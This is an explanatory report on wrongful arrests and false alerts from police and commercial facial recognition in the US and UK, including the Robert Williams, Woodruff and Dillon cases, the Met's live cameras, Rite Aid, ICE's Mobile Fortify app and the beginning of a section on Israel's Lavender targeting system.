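US police are publicly known to have arrested at least 16 people since 2019 after a false facial recognition match. In the best-documented cases, police searched with a poor image, got a match who looked like the culprit, and treated a witness's or an officer's agreement as confirmation. Nobody knows how many other cases there are, because police rarely record what a search leads to.

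### How many cases have become public

The ACLU keeps a running list of people wrongly arrested after false matches. In April 2026 the ACLU's Yu and Wessler named 14. Two months later the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gave a total of 15, because the arrest of Jalil Richardson had come to light. Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, Florida, before prosecutors dropped the charges. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit against a Kentucky detective by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who seems to be missing from both counts and would bring the total to 16.

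Other totals are lower because their scope is narrower. Argueta and colleagues, for example, list nine arrests because they include only those in which a witness picked the innocent suspect. Totals also differ in whether they include disputed cases. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 crack cocaine deal after a search with a poor photograph. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he never obtained the records he needed to challenge it, and he is not on the ACLU's April list.

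"Wrongful" in these counts means that the police arrested someone who had not committed the crime, whether or not the arrest was legal. In one of the cases below, a judge ruled for the detective.

Cases also take a long time to surface. The ACLU of Florida gives both dates for 12 of them:

| Person | Police who sought the arrest | Arrest | Became public | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 | 22 |
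| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Jul 2019 | Jul 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | Jun 2021 | Apr 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | Mar 2022 | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
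| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Jul 2025 | Mar 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 6 |

The median delay is nine and a half months, and two cases took more than three years. One to three arrests are known for each year from 2019 to 2025, but the figures for recent years will probably rise.

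### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later the police arrested Robert Williams, who had been driving home from work outside the city during the theft. The fullest account of the face recognition search is *Expert Witness Report* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers in his lawsuit and based on police emails, forms and sworn testimony.

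The shop's security firm gave Detroit police three stills from a video. The stills were dark and low-resolution, and they showed the thief's face at an angle, partly hidden by a baseball cap. The police passed them to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one and cropped it. She used algorithms from Rank One Computing and NEC to search about 49 million images, including mugshots and current and expired driving-licence photographs.

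The Rank One and NEC algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, but his current one was missing from the list, although it was in the same gallery. NEC's list didn't include him. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

These results should have weakened the case against Williams. Later experiments by Bhatta and colleagues suggest that when a candidate is the right person, that person's other photographs tend to rank highly too.

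The analyst compared the faces and picked Williams, noting several consistent features. She also rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that she could not properly see the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jawline or overall shape of the face. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it.

The ACLU's complaint concerns what the Detroit police did next, and the city settled without admitting liability. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the shop didn't want its employees to have to appear in court. The detective instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked Williams. According to the complaint, another detective had told her that there was already a face recognition match, and she compared the photographs with a still she had brought along.

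The ACLU alleges that the detective's warrant request left out almost all of this, including that the contractor was not an eyewitness. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Three days after Williams's release, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the case. The prosecutor apologised and said her office should not have brought the case on the basis of the police investigation, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the city later paid him $300,000.

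### Porcha Woodruff

In Woodruff's case, the witness was the victim of a carjacking. Detroit police searched for a suspected accomplice using an image of a woman from a petrol station's video. They then put Woodruff's photograph, which they had on file, in a lineup with photographs of other women, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023. According to Yu and Wessler, this visibly distinguished her from the woman in the image. Police held her for about 11 hours.

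Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest troubling "for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). In the judge's view, Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, and the detective had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. The lawyer argued that investigators should have kept digging and said she would appeal.

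### Robert Dillon

The ACLU of Florida alleges that an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's monitor as it showed the security video, and that police found Dillon by searching with those pictures when they could have used the video file. The face in the pictures was small, turned away and partly in shadow. Police searched Florida's shared FACES database, which held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driving-licence photographs in 2022.

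According to the complaint, the investigating officer had several reasons to doubt the result. The restaurant's manager had told him that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon told the officer by phone that he had never visited the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence-plate reader records did not find either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after it. The suspect had apparently ordered his food online or through an app, but the ACLU alleges that nobody asked the restaurant for the order record, which would have shown who he was.

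More than two months after the incident, the manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had not seen the suspect's exchange with the child, and nobody showed the photographs to the child. In the warrant application, the officer presented the manager's choice and the face match as if each supported the other. He did not mention the regular customer, the phone call or the licence-plate search.

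Dillon spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the database, told ABC News that it had trained users properly and that any officer who treated a result as probable cause was solely liable.

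### Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams

Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail over bank frauds committed more than 1,200 miles away. In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from financial institutions in Fargo, North Dakota. Detectives ran security footage images through face recognition software, which matched them to Lipps. They held no lineup. They decided that she resembled the woman in facial features, build and hairstyle, according to *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* (Underhill, 2026), which draws on police records and press reports.

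US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before officers took her to Fargo. The authorities released her after she proved that she had not been in North Dakota when the frauds took place, which detectives could have checked before they asked for a warrant.

In Kimberlee Williams's case, even the origin of the match is unclear. A bank investigator sent an image of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the match came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say that the detectives compared photographs and did not investigate further, although social media posts would have placed her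 in Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail.

### Alvi Choudhury

British police said in late 2025 that they knew of no wrongful arrest from searches of the Police National Database, but one has since become public. Alvi Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Thames Valley Police matched a security camera still of a burglar in Milton Keynes to Choudhury, who lives about 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire police arrested him at Thames Valley's request.

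Choudhury had no criminal convictions. His photograph, which was more than four years old, was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before. Police held him for nearly 10 hours, until the officers who came to interview him agreed that he was clearly not the man in the picture. Comparing the still with a current photograph, or visiting his home before the arrest, might have shown that he was the wrong man as quickly as the interview did. This account comes from his lawyer, and he is claiming damages from both forces.

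### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases described here, police went from a search result to a visual comparison and then to an arrest, without evidence independent of the suspect's face. The ACLU of Florida describes the investigative pattern as "materially identical" in every US case, which is too strong, since Lipps never appeared in a lineup and Woodruff's identification came from the victim.

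Evidence of innocence was often available. Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man in the image. In Parks's case, police did not wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

Written warnings did little to prevent this. The Michigan State Police's report on Robert Williams stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause to arrest. The policies of the police departments that investigated Dillon and Osorio treated a match only as a lead, as did the national guidance for British forces. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a similar policy. None of these warnings specifies what further evidence would be enough. Jacksonville Beach's order gave no such guidance, according to the ACLU of Florida.

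Matches also often passed through several organisations, each knowing less about the result than the one before. In the Dillon case, one sheriff ran the database, another sheriff's sergeant did the search and a city officer applied for the warrant. The judge was told of "a 93% match" but not about the quality of the image or the other candidates.

### What the cases show about race

Most of the people on the April list are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, though Kimberlee Williams and some others are white. The ACLU of Michigan notes that all three people wrongfully arrested in Detroit were Black. Some algorithms do make more false matches for Black faces, so one would expect this pattern if the software contributed to the arrests.

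Even unbiased software could lead to wrongful arrests of mostly Black people if police search for Black suspects, or add Black people to the gallery, disproportionately often. If three quarters of the suspects in Detroit's searches were Black, three wrongful arrests would all be of Black people about 42% of the time by chance. Witnesses and officers can also make errors, especially when they compare faces of another race, as the white contractor who picked Robert Williams did.

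Fourteen cases are too few to separate these causes. "Most" of 14 could mean as few as eight, which, even in a random sample, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 82%. These cases aren't a random sample, since they include only people whose stories became public. Controlled tests, such as the one of the algorithm used on the Police National Database, provide stronger evidence of bias in the software. But they can't show that bias caused a particular arrest, even that of Choudhury, whose age and ethnicity put him in groups with higher false positive rates.

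### The case for police use

Police use face search when they have an image but no name. The officer whose search returned Dillon had already looked through booking photographs and the local sex offender register without success. In such cases, a correct match can identify someone the police would otherwise not find.

According to the ACLU of Ohio, face recognition contributed to police suspicion of Qeyeon Tolbert in a Cleveland murder case. The police searched his home, found evidence there and charged him with the murder. If the prosecution is right, the match helped find a killer. But the police had not told the judge who issued the search warrant that they were relying on face recognition, and the trial judge excluded the evidence. The prosecutors' appeal was still pending in April 2026, when the court received the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

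Supporters of police use also point out that known errors are rare. When Robert Williams sued, they called his arrest an isolated mistake. The volume of searches strengthens this argument. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, or at least 240,000 between January 2024 and June 2026. Florida police are known to have wrongfully arrested three people in that period: Dillon, Burgess and Richardson. Even if all three arrests came from FACES, that would be at most one known wrongful arrest for every 80,000 searches.

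Police also arrest innocent people when no software is involved, for instance because a witness made a mistake. A fair assessment of face searches would therefore compare the wrongful arrests and solved crimes that follow them with those that follow other methods. Individual examples of either outcome are not enough to make that comparison.

### Why the cases give no error rate

One in 80,000 is not the chance that an arrest based on a face match is wrong, because most searches probably lead to no arrest and an unknown number of wrongful arrests never become public. The next table uses made-up values for both unknowns to show how much they affect the estimate.

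| What the rate measures | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known wrongful arrests per search | None beyond those above | 1 in 80,000 |
| Known wrongful arrests per arrest | 1% of searches lead to an arrest | 1 in 800 |
| All wrongful arrests per arrest | Also, one in ten becomes public | 1 in 80 |

The same three cases give rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. To calculate a more reliable rate, a police force would have to record every search, whether it produced a lead, whether an arrest followed, and how the case ended. The ACLU of Florida alleges that the sheriff's office that runs FACES does not audit its accuracy or monitor how other agencies use it.

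Even good records would miss some errors. A defendant may not know that the investigation began with a face search, as the cases of Kimberlee Williams and Tolbert suggest. An innocent person may also plead guilty, and the court would then record the conviction as correct. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, told reporters that people charged based on a scan and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

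The known cases probably over-represent people with unusually good alibis. Dillon, Lipps, Reid, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams all lived in a different state from the crime or hundreds of miles from it. Large galleries do produce lookalikes who live far away, but distance also makes a mistaken match easier to disprove. Someone who lived two streets from the crime and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to show that the match was wrong.

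Police sometimes give figures that are no more useful. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, said that face recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it by itself. He was talking about search results that nobody had investigated, so his figure doesn't contradict the one in 80,000, and it doesn't measure wrongful arrests either.

### Detroit's settlement

The most detailed remedy so far came from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028. Detroit police may now use face recognition only to investigate violent crimes and the most serious home burglaries, which rules out searches over stolen watches, as in Williams's case. They search mugshots first and need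 a supervisor's approval to request a search of the state's database. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on any lead.

Under the agreement, the police may not put someone in a lineup because of a face match unless they have an independent and reliable reason to suspect that person, and they may not arrest someone based only on a match followed by a lineup. A lookalike can lead to both a false match and a mistaken identification by a witness, and these rules address that problem, which is central to these cases. The agreement also protects a ban on using a photograph from the search in the lineup, but that ban alone would achieve little, because a different photograph of the same lookalike would also resemble the culprit.

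Other terms respond directly to what went wrong in Williams's case:

- Only eyewitnesses may take part in lineups, and the officer in charge must not know who the suspect is.
- The report on a lead must describe the probe's defects and give the date of the matching photograph.
- It must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the gallery, and when each was taken.
- Prosecutors must receive the report if they bring charges.

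The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Such an audit can provide one of the denominators missing from error rates, the number of arrests that followed a lead, but it can't establish how many of the people arrested were innocent, because police may arrest the right person on little evidence.

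Facial recognition searches in Detroit have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. The settlement explains only part of the fall, because the police had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case. The ACLU's lists contain no Detroit arrest after hers, but that is weak evidence that the changes worked. There were three known cases between February 2017 and August 2023, or about one every two years. At that rate, there would be about a one in four chance of no cases in the nearly three years up to the June 2026 count.

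Oliver's separate lawsuit against the city ended in August 2024 with a $110,000 payment (Kamani, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, 2026).

### State laws and court rulings

Indiana has adopted the core of the Detroit rule. Its law restricts lineups and also prohibits an arrest based only on a face match followed by a lineup, according to the ACLU of Florida. At least 20 US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have gone further and banned police use of face recognition. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

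Courts have not settled how much evidence police need beyond a match. In Woodruff's case, the U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) ended her claim against the detective without a trial. The detective had a face match, and the victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a match that allegedly had no other evidence to support it. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained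 how he identified Osorio.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they describe a violation of the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his claims. The judge also denied Kilmer, for now, *qualified immunity*, which shields US officials from lawsuits unless they have violated clearly established law. As a district court decision, the ruling does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a witness's choice from a lineup would count as corroboration.

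## What happens when a match is acted on at once?

In the wrongful arrests described above, police had days or months to check a match. With a live camera or a phone app, officers have seconds or minutes, so it matters more how often the system is wrong and whether the person identified can correct a mistake on the spot. London's police report that about one in 170 alerts is false. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had thousands of false alerts and didn't track how often they happened. US immigration agents use an app with no published error rate.

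### Live cameras in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up cameras in a busy street, often on a van, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. When a face's score reaches the threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. A trained operator monitors the video, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, according to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of a judgment discussed below.

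The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs each deployment from 6 January to 16 October. Its entries total 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 of the alerts as false. The threshold was always 0.64, and the watchlists held about 15,000 to 19,000 people.

The 17 false alerts amount to one for every 273,000 faces (0.0004%) and one in every 169 alerts (0.6%). The first rate is close to the FPIR because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. The second is 100% minus the precision.

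The Met's "false alert rate" is the first figure, and the difference can be large on a quiet day. In Harlesden on 26 June, one of six alerts was false. The log puts the rate at 0.018%, because the cameras had seen 5,414 faces, but 17% of the alerts were wrong. (For Uxbridge on 1 October, the published rate is 100 times too low, apparently because somebody added a percent sign to a fraction.)

The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, ran a trial of face recognition cameras at London stations. By June 2026 the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against live face recognition.

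| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | 3.5 million | about 2,100 | 12 | 1 in 290,000 | 0.56% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 1 in 273,000 | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The 2025 figures combine the Met's count of false alerts with the other numbers in South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The railway cameras produced slightly fewer false alerts per face scanned than the Met's, although a rate based on one false alert is very imprecise. That was also their only alert, so they had not identified any wanted person. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with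 still only one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

The Met's share of wrong alerts could be somewhat higher than 0.6%. About 50 alerts are logged as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. If all of those were false, the share would be about 2.3%.

Nobody can calculate how many wanted people the cameras missed. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the Met deletes each watchlist after the deployment, which prevents any independent check. An average deployment in 2026 produced about ten alerts from a list of some 18,000 people, but most of those people probably never passed the cameras. The Met calls each watchlist "bespoke" in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. Yet on 14 October the lists for Wembley and Ealing held 18,544 and 18,541 people, which suggests that much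 the same list goes to every district.

A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest either. In Tooting on 26 March, 15 true alerts led to two arrests, one other outcome and 12 cases of "no action". Over the whole period, about 48% of alerts did not end in an arrest. Watchlists can include missing people as well as suspects, so some of these stops may have been useful without an arrest.

### Who the Met's cameras wrongly flagged

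Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Eight of the ten were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the Met's response that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

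Whether the result was statistically significant depends on the expected share of Black people among the ten if the algorithm treated everyone alike. If that share were half, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time. If it were 30%, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time. The expected share depends on both who passes the cameras and who is on the watchlist.

The Met attributes imbalances in its alerts to where it uses the cameras, and almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average, according to South West Londoner. Big Brother Watch's Jake Hurtfurt told the paper that ethnic minorities were also over-represented on the watchlist. Either factor could raise the number of Black people wrongly flagged, even if the algorithm were unbiased. The 2026 log doesn't record ethnicity, so it can't be used to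 test these explanations for the 17 later false alerts.

The best-known false match involved Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Thompson showed officers several identity documents, but they held him for 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met says nobody has been arrested because of a false alert, which is consistent with this account, but a count of arrests excludes detentions like his.

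Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. They argued that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, but they did not bring a discrimination claim under equality law. The High Court held that the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, commissioner Mark Rowley said the judgment showed that accuracy had been "part of the design from the beginning". But the judges had said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, and they refused to consider expert reports on its effectiveness.

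The Met has since announced an expansion to London's West End. In a Croydon pilot, the Met fixed cameras to street furniture and had staff monitor them remotely, but switched them on only when officers were present.

### South Wales

Live systems have changed a lot since 2017. At that year's Champions League final, South Wales Police's system flagged 2,470 people and correctly identified 173 of them, so 93% of the alerts were false, according to The Verge Today's *South Wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security*. The gallery held 500,000 images, far more than a Met watchlist. Eight Met deployments over the weekend of the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 produced 221 alerts, one of which was false.

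In August 2025 Peskett, a local democracy reporter, wrote that South Wales Police had recorded no incorrect interventions in five years, after recording hundreds in the first few years. An intervention means the force sent an officer in response to an alert, so this count would leave out false alerts that an operator rejected. But Computer Weekly reported that the force has also said it had no false alerts for several years.

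South Wales Police's system had led to 93 arrests in more than 150 deployments since 2017, at a cost of over £3.5 million. That is about 0.6 arrests per deployment, compared with five for the Met in 2026. South Wales Police mostly uses the cameras at major events, while the Met mostly uses them in high-crime areas, where more wanted people may pass.

### Rite Aid's pharmacies

From at least 2012 until 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops to spot customers it had judged likely to steal. The system alerted staff when a customer matched someone on the company's watchlist. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. The case ended in a settlement, so no court has tested the allegations.

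According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), Rite Aid did not keep low-quality images out of its system, and many of the tens of thousands of images on its watchlist were poor. The images came from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories. The FTC says the system produced thousands of false matches. Some were with people Rite Aid had enrolled after incidents thousands of miles away, and the system flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country.

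Poor images may explain some of this, as may a nationwide watchlist full of people who were unlikely to visit a given shop. Staff could have treated distance as a reason to doubt a match, but the FTC says that Rite Aid did not train them adequately or warn them that the system could be wrong. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match", and the company required them to, but didn't check that they did.

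Rite Aid's facial recognition systems were more likely to give false alerts in shops in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white, according to WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition*. The company also placed the systems disproportionately in neighbourhoods where the largest group was not white, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Customers in those neighbourhoods were therefore more likely to be scanned and to be in a shop with frequent false alerts.

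The two rates calculated for London are not available for Rite Aid, because the company had no working procedure for tracking false matches or what staff did about them. Under the settlement, it agreed not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If it uses such systems later, it must set up a programme to monitor the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

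Rite Aid said the system was a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use to photograph a person in the street and search for their identity. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, whose inventory of AI systems lists the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier.

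According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a privacy analysis that the department wrote in February 2025, the app sends the photograph to a CBP service designed for checking travellers. If that finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints, which the app compares with the government's largest biometric database. Agents may scan citizens as well as immigrants, and people cannot decline to be scanned. The department keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing. ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report that the project cites.

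The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The Met's 17 false alerts work out to about one per 5 billion comparisons of a passer-by with a person on the watchlist. At that rate, searching 1.2 billion images for someone who wasn't among them would return a false match about one time in five.

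The app's actual rate could be very different. A search may cover only part of the databases, and the false positive rate of NEC's algorithm may not rise with the size of the gallery. But a photograph taken during a street stop may be worse than a standard test portrait.

In 2025, agents detained a woman during an immigration raid in Oregon and scanned her face with the app to identify her. The app gave two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes the testimony by a CBP official that made the case public. As with the wrongful arrests, one known case among 100,000 uses doesn't provide an error rate.

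According to 404 Media, ICE has told lawmakers that the app provides a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The Oregon case contradicts this, because the app returned two different names for the same person. Even when a face match is correct, the immigration status on file may be wrong.

The department's own documents describe something less certain. One privacy analysis, for a version of the technology meant for local police, says that officers will use it to verify a person's identity and, "if warranted, investigate" their immigration status. An investigation would be unnecessary if the match had already established that status. "Verify" is also misleading when officers don't know whom they have stopped, because the system then has to search for an identity rather than confirm one. ICE instructed staff to use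 Mobile Fortify on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know".

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, which runs to June 2026, lists no accuracy test or threshold for the app and no audit of its results. According to the WIRED report, the department approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators had urged ICE to stop using the app, warning that such technology was often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour.

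### Extension to local police

The department has instead widened access. 404 Media reported in November 2025 that CBP had launched a separate app, Mobile Identify, for local officers who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app tells the officer either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. If the officer sees only that instruction, they have no candidate photograph to compare with the person's face and cannot review the match at the scene.

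In June 2026 another privacy analysis revealed a "Task Force Module" that had launched the previous September. Biometric Update thought it was probably Mobile Fortify under another name. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could receive it. It was unclear how officers would be trained, whether anyone could audit the results or how a person could challenge a wrong match. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) had criticised the plan earlier that month.

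The department also wants to combine its agencies' face, fingerprint and iris searches in one system that would handle both identity checks and investigative searches. WIRED reported the plan in February 2026 and questioned how workable it was, because the agencies' records are in different formats. Combining the two kinds of search could make errors more likely if agents treated the top candidate from an investigative search as a confirmed identity.

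A wrong identification could affect someone long after the stop if it entered a shared record. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court documents show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. The documents come from a Maine lawsuit brought by people who observe ICE operations.

British police in South Wales and Gwent also use a phone app to identify suspects who refuse to give their details or give false ones, as well as people who are missing, unconscious or dead. In its first few months the app led to ten arrests in South Wales, and six uses in Gwent produced three matches, according to Swansea Bay News' *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app*.

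### Checks on a match

| | Met cameras | Rite Aid | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.64, published | No figure in the FTC's announcement | No figure in the policy timeline |
| Gallery | About 15,000 to 19,000 people | Tens of thousands of images | Databases with over 1.2 billion images |
| Who reviews the match | Trained officers at the scene | Shop staff with inadequate training | The agent at the scene |
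| Chance to contest it | Person can show identity documents | Covert system, so the person may not know of the match | Person can't refuse the scan, and ICE reportedly ranks the result above a birth certificate |

The Met has the smallest gallery of the three and publishes the most about its errors. ICE's Mobile Fortify has by far the largest gallery, and the public has the least evidence about its accuracy, even though its errors can lead to detention or deportation. ICE could publish a log like the Met's, with each scan, result and outcome, without revealing anyone's identity.

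In principle, someone flagged in London also has more protection. Even a correct alert does not by itself give British police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain a person for questioning, according to a study in the journal *Data & Policy* described by South West Londoner. A person therefore doesn't have to cooperate merely because the cameras flagged them. Thompson's experience suggests this protection can be weak in practice. Officers did not accept his documents and threatened to arrest him when he refused a further check.

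A birth certificate doesn't depend on the person's appearance, so it can expose an error that a second look at two similar faces would miss. ICE may have a reason to distrust the certificate, which usually has no photograph and could belong to someone else. But if the app and the certificate give different names, at least one of them is wrong or belongs to another person, and an agent who always believes the app will never find out which.

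## What is known about errors in choosing people for military attack?

No military has published error rates for the way it chooses people to attack. The evidence comes from leaked documents, soldiers who spoke anonymously, and official inquiries into individual strikes. The most widely quoted figure is an error rate of about 10% for Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza. It comes from unnamed Israeli officers and is easy to misread.

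### The reporting on Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The officers described software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

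Lavender classifies people by status rather than identifying them as a face recognition system does, so its typical error is to mark a civilian as a fighter. Its exact inputs are secret, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" that uses phone data, social media connections, contacts and photographs. That machine would give a higher rating to someone who was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or moved house often.

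Human Rights Watch (2024) found a technical description, probably of Lavender or a closely related system, in a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science. The system uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. Developers give the algorithm a small set of people they believe to be militants and a large set whose status they don't know. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the first set, then rates everyone else by how closely they resemble it. The interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) gives a similar account. In it, Rehak, a computer scientist, calls the result a statistical "likeness" converted to a scale of 1 to 100. As with similarity scores in face recognition, a rating of 90 therefore need not mean a 90% probability that the person is a militant.

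Police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives can resemble militants in whom they call and where they go. The intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes marked such people as militants, as well as people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

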